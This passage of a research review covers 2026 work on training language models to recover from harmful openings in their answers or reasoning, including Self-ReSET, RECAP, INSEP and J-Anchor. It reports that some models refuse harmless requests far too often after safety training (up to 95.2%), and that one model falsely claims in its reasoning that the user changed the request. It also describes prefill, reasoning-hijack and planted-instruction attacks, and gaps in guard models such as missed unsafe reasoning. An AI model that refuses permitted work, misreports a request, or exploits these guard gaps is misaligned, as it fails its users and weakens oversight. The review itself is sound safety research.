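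Recovery examples hardly helped Gemma2-9B. One jailbreak, which scrambles a request's word order, succeeded 82% of the time with or without them. Coalson and Hong found that this attack reduced activity along the recovery-trained model's refusal direction by 96.4%, and that restoring it cut the attack's success rate to zero. The training had taught the model to refuse later in the text, but its refusals still depended on the same internal signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* also reports little benefit against reworded jailbreaks on this model, though both teams may have used the same published version.

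### New wording instead of new length

Openings can also be unfamiliar in their phrasing. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mainly aim to protect open-weight models from attackers who edit the weights to remove the refusal direction, but they also train on a form of Qi's recovery examples. At each training step, they draw one of 86 affirmative openings for each harmful request and make the model more likely to refuse after it. They test on a separate set of openings, which includes a different format where the request reappears as a heading.

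On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the average score under these openings fell from 0.339 to 0.036 across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The recovery examples account for about half of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B, where the score was 0.101 for the undefended model, 0.062 after INSEP training without the openings, and 0.022 after training with them.

Leaving out the openings also made the model easier to attack by editing its weights. Harm under the simplest such attack rose from 0.052 to 0.270. But leaving out the ordinary refusal examples instead had almost the same effect (0.263), so the benefit may come from more refusal training rather than from the openings specifically.

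Training on harmful openings doesn't by itself guarantee a safer model. ART, a rival defence that also trains on them, scored 0.286 on average, only a little better than no defence, and it made Qwen2.5-7B three times as harmful as the undefended model. Such training isn't always necessary, either. LAT, which disturbs the model's activations during training, brought the average down to 0.003 without the recovery examples that INSEP uses, although one model trained with LAT refused 86% of harmless prompts.

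Brugere and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that recovery can extend to openings with new wording, at least when the training openings are varied. But their openings are only a few words long, so this evidence doesn't apply to the decline at 500 tokens.

### Thinking hijacked by planted instructions

All the training described in this section concerns harmful requests. An agent that reads web pages or files can also be misled by text planted there to change its behavior. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that planted text imitating a model's own thinking can redirect current open-weight agents.

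Reasoning doesn't reliably catch such interference. In an experiment from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked DeepSeek's distilled 7B model for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the idea of antibiotics. Even with a warning about the true topic, the model falsely wrote in its thinking that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, and then produced a haiku about them.

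No published work seems to train reasoning models to recover from planted instructions. The nearest equivalents use thinking text but are in mathematics. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) starts from a correct solution to a problem the model can reliably solve. It keeps the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning, replaces roughly the next tenth with a passage containing a misleading step or garbled text, and makes the model continue from there. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* uses the model's own wrong solutions and tests recovery at nine depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

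Adapting recovery training to planted instructions would require a different reward. A guard model checks for harmful output, so it would not penalize a model for following a planted instruction when the result is harmless, such as a haiku about antibiotics. Grading would have to take into account what the user asked for and which text the model was allowed to take instructions from.

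## May 2026: Training on the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP makes a model continue from flawed reasoning that another model wrote before training began. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind backtracking or *Any-Depth Alignment*) published Self-ReSET, which instead makes the model continue from its own unsafe reasoning, collected as it trains. They compared Self-ReSET with RECAP, which they had to rebuild from its description, and their version of RECAP produced much smaller gains than the original had.

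### The objection to fixed prefixes

A fixed set of prefixes covers only a few of the ways reasoning can go wrong, and text from another model may be quite unlike the mistakes the trained model makes. Those mistakes also change during training, which a set of prefixes written beforehand can't reflect. For example, a model may at first help with openly harmful requests but soon stop, after which most of its failures might start with an excuse, such as a guess that the user is a student.

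Zhou and colleagues call RECAP on-policy because the model in training writes every continuation, but Zhang and colleagues object that the starting points are not on-policy. Unlike RECAP, Self-ReSET trains the model to correct mistakes it made itself.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) makes a related objection to fine-tuning on a stronger model's safe reasoning, arguing that a model that copies another's style either fails to learn the safety lessons or loses some reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with the loss of reasoning ability. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.0% to 46.0%, and fine-tuning on SafeChain, a larger dataset of the same kind, lowered it to 39.0%, whereas none of the reinforcement learning methods lowered it.

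Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RECAP twice, once with prefixes from the usual DeepSeek 7B model and once with prefixes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family. The results differed by less than one point on all six tests, so it seems to matter little which other model writes the prefixes. This counts against part of the case for training on the model's own unsafe reasoning, but the experiment didn't include prefixes from Qwen3-4B itself, which might have worked better.

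### How Self-ReSET works

The model first responds to ordinary training prompts. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, then labels each token of the thinking text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Each label applies to all the text up to that token, and Self-ReSET treats "controversial" as unsafe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained its guard model to detect where a text becomes harmful. The team had several language models continue the text from each token. It labeled a token unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were harmful or controversial and another model classified the text up to that token as unsafe. All later tokens in that text got the same label.

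In Self-ReSET, two unsafe labels in a row mark a failure, since a single one may be noise. If lₖ is 1 when the guard labels token k unsafe and 0 when it doesn't, then

failure: lₖ = 1 and lₖ₊₁ = 1 for some k

cut: t* = the smallest k for which lₖ = 1

Software keeps the thinking up to token t* and stores it with the prompt. (Taken literally, the rule has a small flaw. A stray unsafe label near the beginning would move the cut there, even if the real failure came much later.)

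The store, or buffer, holds 256 prefixes, and new failures replace the oldest ones. Training takes prefixes from the buffer first and uses ordinary prompts only when it is empty. The model writes 16 continuations of each prefix and is trained on them using DAPO, with updates only on the newly written text. The guard doesn't check these continuations for new failures, so they never enter the buffer. Otherwise, the buffer could fill with errors built on earlier errors.

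An answer scores 1 if it is safe and, for a harmless request, not a refusal. Otherwise it scores 0. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a version of the guard that judges finished text, decides whether an answer is safe and whether it is a refusal. The harmless requests are important because a model trained only to pass the guard's safety check can learn to refuse too often. When the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B this way, its refusal rate in thinking mode rose from 6.5% to 95.2%.

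The buffer rules imply a cycle that the paper doesn't describe. Each step generates 1,024 responses to 64 prompts, about half of which are harmful requests. Early in training, one step could fill the buffer. If prefixes leave the buffer after use, as the rule about an empty buffer suggests, the next four steps would use only stored prefixes and add no new ones, so prefixes would be at most about four updates old. As the model becomes safer, it produces fewer failures, and training gradually shifts back to ordinary prompts. RECAP instead puts prefixes on half of its safety prompts throughout training.

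Self-ReSET has no counterpart to RECAP's fearful prefixes. The guard checks for harmful content and wouldn't flag reasoning that leans towards a needless refusal, so the model isn't deliberately trained to recover from it.

### One failure, followed through the loop

The untrained Llama 8B model gave an unsafe answer to the breathalyser puzzle mentioned earlier, although its method would make the device report too much alcohol and so wouldn't help a drunk driver. The table uses invented numbers to follow a similar failure through training.

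| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | The model writes 600 tokens of thinking and a harmful answer |
| Labelling | The guard labels the first 179 tokens safe and the rest unsafe |
| Storage | Software stores the request and the first 180 tokens |
| Replay | The model continues from token 181, sixteen times |
| Grading | Two continuations end in a refusal and earn 1, and fourteen comply and earn 0 |
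| Update | Each recovery gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38 |
| Afterwards | The prefix leaves the buffer, and software stores none of the continuations |

If all sixteen had complied, the model would have learned nothing, and it would see the failure again only if it made a similar mistake on a later pass. Cutting early should make such groups less common. If the model recovers from a prefix 15% of the time, the most that the guard's 85% rule allows, at least one of 16 continuations recovers in 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%, of groups. This estimate is rough because the rule describes how other models continue the text. Zhang and colleagues say that the early cut makes recovery easier to learn, but they report no comparison with later cuts.

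After training, the Llama model's reasoning describes the same request as "a bit concerning", considers whether the user is a student, and concludes that the answer could lead to misuse. The model then refuses. In a second example, a request for a fabricated news story, it never starts to comply. Self-ReSET evidently also teaches models to avoid unsafe reasoning, but its overall safety scores don't measure how much of the gain comes from avoiding unsafe reasoning and how much from recovering from it.

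### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. One run took about 150 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The training prompts were all direct requests, so the jailbreaks in the tests were a new kind of prompt. The tests used LlamaGuard-3 to judge safety and GPT-4o to judge refusals, and neither was used in training.

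All figures are percentages, and higher is better. HarmBench consists of 400 plainly harmful requests, and the next three columns are jailbreak tests.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | SafeUnlearning | Fortress | XSTest | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B, untrained | 23.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 49.6 | 91.2 | 51.9 |
| DAPO | 86.1 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 66.4 | 95.2 | 50.2 |
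| RECAP | 86.9 | 74.9 | 84.9 | 69.5 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1 | 91.3 | 95.6 | 82.4 | 96.4 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, untrained | 30.1 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 96.4 | 44.4 |
| DAPO | 97.3 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 46.5 |
| RECAP | 97.8 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 94.4 | 43.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.4 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 63.3 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 60.0 |
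| DAPO | 89.0 | 82.8 | 89.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 60.0 |
| RECAP | 84.7 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 62.5 | 96.2 | 62.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.1 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 62.3 |

Self-ReSET scored highest with every model on all four jailbreak tests, one of which is not shown here. Its average lead over RECAP on these tests was 12 points with the 7B model, 3 with the Llama model and 12 with Qwen3-8B. On plainly harmful requests, it had little or no advantage with the DeepSeek models. STAR-1 reached 92.4% on HarmBench with the 7B model, seven points more than Self-ReSET.

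These results support Self-ReSET more clearly than they support the argument that RECAP's main problem is unfamiliar text. The rebuilt RECAP took its unsafe prefixes from DeepSeek's Qwen 7B, which is also one of the three models in the experiment, so an earlier version of that model had written the prefixes it trained on. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, Self-ReSET's lead should have been smallest on that model. Instead, it was largest there and smallest on the Llama model, for which the prefixes came from a different model.

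Out-of-date prefixes could still explain the gap, but so could other differences between the methods. RECAP uses 500-word prefixes, while Self-ReSET cuts at the first sign of unsafe reasoning and uses more prefixes when the model fails more often. Separating these explanations would require collecting the model's own failures once, before training, and then treating them exactly as Self-ReSET does, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

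Over-refusal hardly changed. After Self-ReSET training, the two DeepSeek models answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions than before, and Qwen3-8B answered slightly fewer. Training without overcautious prefixes evidently did no harm here, though nobody tested whether these models recover when their reasoning starts with a mistaken refusal.

On the AIME mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose by one to three points on the 2024 problems but stayed within a point of the untrained models' scores on the 2025 problems. Self-ReSET therefore preserves mathematical ability, but there is little evidence that it improves that ability.

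Zhang and colleagues also report that Self-ReSET reaches a given level of safety with fewer prompts than DAPO. This is partly because replaying a stored prefix adds training but apparently doesn't count as using a new prompt. In the main comparison, they gave DAPO and RECAP six passes through the data and Self-ReSET three, which may have roughly offset the extra training from replay. The data-efficiency curves are weaker evidence than the main results because Qwen3Guard-Gen both provided the training reward and scored safety for the curves.

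### Longer unsafe openings

The researchers tested whether recovery depends on catching a mistake early. They collected unsafe thinking on WildJailbreak prompts and made the models continue from its first 50 to 750 tokens, or from all of it. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | All of the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B, DAPO | 31.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
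| RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, DAPO | 52.8 | 35.8 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 56.6 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

The paper describes Self-ReSET's recovery as stable at every depth, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, but the 7B model's score fell by almost half. On two of the three models, Self-ReSET still did better after a complete unsafe chain of thought than RECAP did after 50 tokens.

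The trained models probably didn't write these openings, although the paper calls them self-generated. The percentages fit a fixed number of openings for each model (131, 123 and 106) across all training methods, so every version most likely continued from the untrained model's thinking. Using the same openings makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't show how well a trained model recovers from the mistakes it still makes.

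After RECAP, 40.7% of the Llama model's answers were safe in this test, compared with 98.1% in RECAP's own paper, where Peng and colleagues replaced all of the model's thinking with flawed reasoning. The requests probably explain much of the difference. The paper used openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, so a model could ignore the flawed reasoning and refuse based on the request alone. This test used disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and the researchers chose cases in which a model's thinking had already gone wrong. Near-perfect recovery on StrongREJECT may therefore be weak evidence that a model will recover when the request looks innocent.

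### Hijacks that are hard to detect

H-CoT, the attack that hides a harmful request in harmless-looking reasoning, was again the hardest test. Zhang and colleagues used hijacks made for DeepSeek-R1, the model from which the two distilled models were made.

| Training | DeepSeek Qwen 7B: safe answers (%) | DeepSeek Llama 8B: safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| STAR-1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DAPO | 3.0 | 1.0 |
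| RECAP | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5 | 37.0 |

Self-ReSET did much better than everything else, but 76.5% and 63.0% of attempts still produced an unsafe answer, so an attacker with a few tries would almost certainly succeed.

RECAP did much better against H-CoT in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but so did their untrained models, so their set-up was probably easier.

### Why RECAP gained less in the re-test

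On Qwen3-8B, adding RECAP's prefixes to DAPO changed the WildJailbreak score from 82.8% to 80.2% and the Fortress score from 62.7% to 62.5%. The prefixes don't appear to have helped, though the 2.6-point drop on WildJailbreak could easily be chance with 250 prompts. In Peng and colleagues' experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B, the prefixes raised WildJailbreak from 80.7% to 90.7% and Fortress from 74.5% to 84.5%. Plain DAPO scored about the same on WildJailbreak in both studies, so the prefixes had similar room to raise that score.

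Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed prefixes help less as models become better at reasoning. Across their three models, RECAP's gain over DAPO does shrink as AIME 2024 accuracy rises, from about 5 points to 3 to slightly below zero. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and Qwen3-4B doesn't obviously fit it.

The studies also differed in many other ways. The middle column gives the settings of RECAP's main experiments, which the Qwen3-4B runs presumably shared.

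| | Peng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Prompts | 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless, 3,000 mathematics | 1,500 harmful, 1,500 harmless |
| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 6 |
| Safety reward | Graded score from Granite Guardian | Yes-or-no verdict from Qwen3Guard-Gen |
| Choice of unsafe prefix | One that LlamaGuard labels unsafe, from five samples | From the same 7B model, with no selection mentioned |
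| Main safety judge | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard-3 |

Both teams also trained the Llama 8B model, and RECAP was less effective in Zhang's experiments there too. On WildJailbreak, RECAP's prefixes removed 58% of the unsafe answers left by DAPO in Peng's experiments and 43% in Zhang's. On Fortress, they removed 58% in Peng's and 28% in Zhang's. The choice of model therefore can't be the whole explanation. Something about the rebuilt version or the way it was tested made RECAP less effective even on a model where it worked.

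The reward alone is unlikely to be the cause, since RECAP kept its lead when Peng and colleagues switched to yes-or-no verdicts. The selection of prefixes seems more likely. DeepSeek's 7B model sometimes reasons safely, so without a filter, some of the "unsafe" prefixes would have been safe. Peng and colleagues found that training on safe prefixes is worse than training on none. Six passes over a fixed set of prefixes may also have been too many, since a model learns nothing more from a prefix once it always recovers from it.

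Zhang's team and RECAP's developers each had their own method to promote, so neither comparison is neutral. Running RECAP's code, which is now public, unchanged on Qwen3-8B would settle much of the question.

### How much depends on the guard

Self-ReSET uses the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream to select the failures it trains on, and one of the evaluations uses the same model to identify failures. Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of responses with unsafe thinking, as flagged by the guard, that still give a safe answer. Self-ReSET had a clearly higher recovery rate than DAPO and RECAP on WildJailbreak and Fortress.

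The guard has difficulty with thinking text. In the Qwen team's own tests, its first alarm came in the right sentence for almost 86% of harmful answers. When the text included thinking, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared the guard's labels with GPT-4o's on 2,935 partial chains of thought. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's alarms, and they conclude that false alarms are rare. But their counts imply that GPT-4o labeled only about 340 of the chains safe, and the guard flagged 104 of those, or about 30%. The agreement rate was high because most of the chains were unsafe. The guard also missed 904 of the chains that GPT-4o labeled unsafe, or about 35%.

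The guard's false alarms should do little damage in training. If the flagged reasoning was safe, most or all of its continuations will be safe too, and the model will learn little or nothing from the group. Misses matter more because a failure the guard doesn't flag never enters the buffer. Self-ReSET may therefore give the model the least practice with well-disguised unsafe reasoning, which would fit its low scores on H-CoT.

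False alarms are a bigger problem for the recovery rate, because safe thinking followed by a safe answer counts as a recovery if the guard flags the thinking. Suppose the guard catches 65% of unsafe thinking and wrongly flags 30% of safe thinking. If 80% of a model's thinking is unsafe, about one alarm in ten is false. If training reduces the unsafe share to 20%, about two alarms in three are false. The recovery rate would then rise even if the model were no better at recovering. The safe thinking in the check may have been unusually borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it would still favour whichever model reasons most safely.

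The main jailbreak results avoid this problem because LlamaGuard-3 judged only the answers and was not used in training. But it is not an especially good judge. In the Qwen team's tests on seven English datasets, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful responses caught, averaged 70.7 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the team's own best guard. Judges can also disagree widely about the same model. After the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B for safety and helpfulness, one outside judge rated 83.4% of its WildJailbreak responses as safe and another rated 97.4% as safe. That difference is about as large as Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP on Qwen3-8B. A lenient judge would affect both methods, so the lead is probably real, but human ratings like those Peng and colleagues collected would make its size more certain.

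None of these judges looked at whether the thinking was safe, and Self-ReSET, like RECAP, doesn't reward safe thinking.

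## 2026: Why models follow a bad start, and whether they notice it is not theirs

RECAP and Self-ReSET reward a model for recovering from a bad start, but neither method depends on knowing why the model would otherwise follow it. Researchers offered several explanations in 2026. A model may tend to continue whatever is already written, or its tendency to refuse may weaken even though it still recognises the harm. It may also have settled on an answer before it starts reasoning. Each explanation implies that recovery training needs to fix a different problem. Some researchers also asked whether models can tell that someone else wrote the opening, and whether noticing this helps them recover.

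### The pull of existing text

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, blame a property that normally makes language models useful. As a text gets going, each sentence narrows down what can sensibly follow, so the model's predictions become more confident. They call this autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, for any small number ε there is a position in the answer after which

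P_base(next token | request, answer so far) > 1 − ε

This applies to refusals and harmful answers alike, and it would explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, which change the score of each possible token, which in turn changes the probabilities p. The last step depends on the matrix A = diag(p) − p pᵀ, whose size has an upper limit:

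‖A‖² ≤ 1 − P(next token)² < 2ε

If the model is already almost certain of the next token, a small change in the scores hardly affects its prediction, so training has little effect at that position. Lyu and colleagues show that this holds for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO lowers the probability of harmful answers but has little effect on their later tokens. This formalizes the simple explanation suggested earlier for the weak training signal that Bach and colleagues describe.

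The theorem assumes far more certainty than real models have. ‖A‖ never exceeds 0.5, whatever the probabilities, so a limit of √(2ε) is informative only if the next token has a probability above 0.875. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on Qi's 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, the average probability rose sharply after the first tokens, but only to around 0.5. They treat the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption. The average probably includes both near-certain tokens and tokens with several plausible alternatives, so the argument may hold for many tokens but not all. The proof also requires that training change the parameters only slightly, which alone limits how much later predictions can change.

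Even the softer version helps explain why so few recovery examples can have such a large effect. The first word of a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening, so it produces a strong training signal however late in the answer it comes.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models follow the most recent text, a refusal at the start of an answer should give little protection against harmful text that comes after it. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut off refusals at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer and had the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

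They then trained the Llama model further in three ways. The table gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens (%) | Harmful opening, 100 tokens (%) | Harmful text inside a refusal, 25 tokens (%) | Harmful text inside a refusal, 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
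| Refusals after harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

In the first row, it made practically no difference whether the model had begun by refusing. In the second row, practice with harmful openings also helped against harmful text further in. The training prevented 60% to 76% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though the paper describes this transfer as poor. The paper used openings of exactly 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length up to 100, so their original method might have done better.

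For the third row, Lyu and colleagues looked for the places where recovery is hardest. For each refusal, software tries 32 random positions, adds 50 harmful tokens at each one and calculates

margin = (average log-probability of the next harmful tokens) − (average log-probability of the likeliest of four short refusals)

A large margin means the model strongly favours continuing the harmful text. The model is trained to refuse from the position with the largest margin. On Llama 2, this also worked almost as well against harmful openings as training on openings did. On Gemma 2 it was less effective, and 25-token openings succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after training on openings.

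The new training also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes on Llama 2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. But that comparison is with the original chat model, so some of the gain may come from extra refusal training of any kind. These attack results also don't measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

All of these were chat models, but reasoning models that drift are often in a similar situation, because their thinking can start sensibly and turn harmful later. RECAP places flawed text only at the beginning of the thinking, so it may give models too little practice recovering when harmful reasoning starts later. Self-ReSET's prefixes include any safe reasoning that came before the failure, which could be one reason for its better results on jailbreaks.

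The last part of a prefix also seems to matter in commercial models. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that flawed thinking alone barely affected three models, but adding the beginning of an answer made two of them much more likely to comply.

### A refusal signal that fades

The tendency to stay consistent describes a model's behaviour without explaining what happens inside it. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked two internal signals while chat models processed a harmful opening. (This is not the Yang team that tested unhelpful thoughts in 2025.) They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations at a middle layer into words. One signal is how strongly the activations point towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other is how strongly they point towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both are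 relative to harmless conversations:

z = (signal − its average in harmless conversations) / (its standard deviation in harmless conversations)

Both signals weakened during the opening, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the opening, it had dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model continued. The refusal signal recovered more strongly when an attack failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* had similarly found that a probe could detect harm in the activations of models that went on complying.

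The fading might result from the failure rather than cause it. A model halfway through a list of instructions is unlikely to apologise, so a measure based on apologetic words would probably fall whatever made the model continue.

To test causation, Yang and colleagues pushed the refusal signal back up during the opening, and again whenever it dropped during the rest of the answer. Just before the opening begins, software records both signals and sets a target:

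target = ρ · max(refusal signal, harmfulness signal)

It then adds whatever is missing. As a control, the team applied the same rule along random directions in the activations. The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT requests after 500 harmful tokens.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma 4 E4B (%) | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
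| Random directions | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Refusal signal | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

On three of the models, the refusal signal clearly mattered more than disturbance in general. On Gemma 4, random pushes worked just as well. Those pushes may have garbled the output, which would count as protection here because only harmful answers raise the attack success rate.

The experiment also did more than undo the fading, since it used a factor ρ of 2 or 3 to target at least double the original refusal signal. The result shows that a strong refusal signal is enough to stop a harmful answer, but it does not establish that the answer became harmful because the signal faded.

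Over-refusal on XSTest rose by at most four points, partly because a rule allows intervention only when one of the signals is high before the opening.

If this account is right, recovery training has to teach the model to keep refusing for as long as it recognises the harm. Measuring both signals in a recovery-trained model would test this directly, but *J-Anchor* doesn't include that test. Coalson and Hong's results suggest that such training doesn't always make the refusal signal more robust, since their recovery-trained Gemma2-9B still depended on a signal that a jailbreak could suppress. It also isn't clear whether the same fading happens in thinking text, because Yang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with thinking turned off.

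### Whether thinking changes the decision

Reasoning models, unlike chat models, can reconsider before they answer, but they may rarely do so. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse.

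Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. This held among harmful requests alone and among harmless requests alone, so the probe wasn't just detecting whether a request was harmful. The first word itself was almost useless for predicting refusal.

The team then cut the models' thinking off at various points and generated eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. This is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they are evenly split. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking.

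An average of 0.2 could mean that almost every response had a small chance of going the other way, or that about one cut in five still had even odds of either outcome. Later recovery could make a difference in those undecided cases, so the result does not rule it out.

Turning thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. With thinking on, three of the four models became more compliant and the fourth refused more, so none became both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones.

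Ri and colleagues also examined switches between refusal and compliance within the thinking. Other language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the thinking texts switched sides at least once. For each switch, the team generated 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome.

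According to Ri, a model can write "but wait" without changing its answer. RECAP's late reflections are therefore not necessarily counterevidence, even though more than a third of the first reflections came in the second half of the model's own thinking. Ri's account also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that RECAP models nearly always answered safely even with no chance to reflect first.

Still, Ri's results don't show that RECAP's reflections have no effect. RECAP wasn't among the six training methods they tested, and none of their main experiments started a model from flawed reasoning. The switches that had a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the expected direction, so some switches are useful.

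The probe also predicts what a model will do when no one alters its reasoning. Peng and colleagues changed safety scores considerably by swapping in another model's first 200 words, so an outcome that is predictable at the first token can still be changed. Applying the before-and-after test to RECAP's reflections would show how many of them change the answer.

### Whether training creates recovery or releases it

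If the outcome depends mostly on the early reasoning, a little help at that stage might be enough. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method in which a guard model scores each reasoning step. When a score is too low, software discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again. The researchers tested SafeThink on six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text.

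Across five of the models, the average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%. Allowing the reminder only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

The reminder did not change the models' parameters, so the models must already have been able to respond safely. For example, training R1-Onevision for reasoning had raised its attack success rate on one test from 19.1% to 69.1%, and the reminder lowered it to 5.7%.

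The models rarely used this ability unprompted. When Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 versions of the next step without the reminder, even the safest scored below the safety threshold. With the reminder, the safest of two samples was enough to reach it.

The reminder's wording also mattered, since "Wait, think again" did little and only reminders that mentioned safety worked well. In the 2025 mathematics experiments, a plain "wait" had helped considerably. This difference fits the idea that models told to recheck their reasoning look for errors rather than harm.

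However, SafeThink uses a guard model to detect when something has gone wrong and a reminder to direct the model to what it should consider. It therefore shows that these models can turn back when prompted, but not that they can recognize when to do so without help, which a recovery-trained model must also do.

The resampling result also suggests a possible limit of reinforcement learning, because RECAP and Self-ReSET can reinforce recovery only if at least one of 16 continuations recovers. Safe continuations evidently aren't always as rare as in that result, since RECAP's two main models answered safely almost half the time after a harmful opening, even before training. A response can also recover later if its next step is unsafe. For prefixes from which a model never recovers, a temporary reminder during training might produce some recoveries to reinforce, but SafeThink doesn't include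 any training.

Making a model refuse more often is easier than teaching it when to refuse. *ThinkSafe* steers a model towards refusal, has it write safe reasoning in its own style and then fine-tunes it on that reasoning. Ri and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, and harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. They also tested three methods that insert safety text into the thinking. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, these methods roughly halved harmful compliance but at least doubled refusals of harmless requests.

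SafeThink may avoid some of this because it intervenes only when the guard raises an alarm. In its main results, accuracy on visual mathematics problems was almost unchanged, at 63.5%. But these problems seldom look dangerous, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

### Whether models notice inserted text

A model could also recover by recognising that it didn't write the opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, to avoid triggering ordinary refusals. They asked each question in seven ways and kept only those the model always answered the same way. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option in imitation thinking, at the start of the answer, or as an earlier reply.

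A model resists an insertion if it ends up departing from the inserted preference, and detects it if, when asked afterwards, it correctly states that some of its text was inserted. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was, and raised no false alarms on its own text. When the insertion was in its thinking, it detected 35% of the insertions and resisted 49%.

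The paper's results imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the thinking insertions it detected and nearly two fifths of those it didn't. Detection may have helped the model resist, but resisting could also have made detection more likely. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered, and a model that has just contradicted its earlier text has a good reason to suspect that text.

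Other results suggest that recovery doesn't depend on detection. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, the Claude models detected it more often, but the rewriting had no consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended instead on whether the text went against a model's usual preference, which made the odds of resisting 6.5 to 32 times higher across all eight models. Four of the models almost never detected an insertion but still resisted some.

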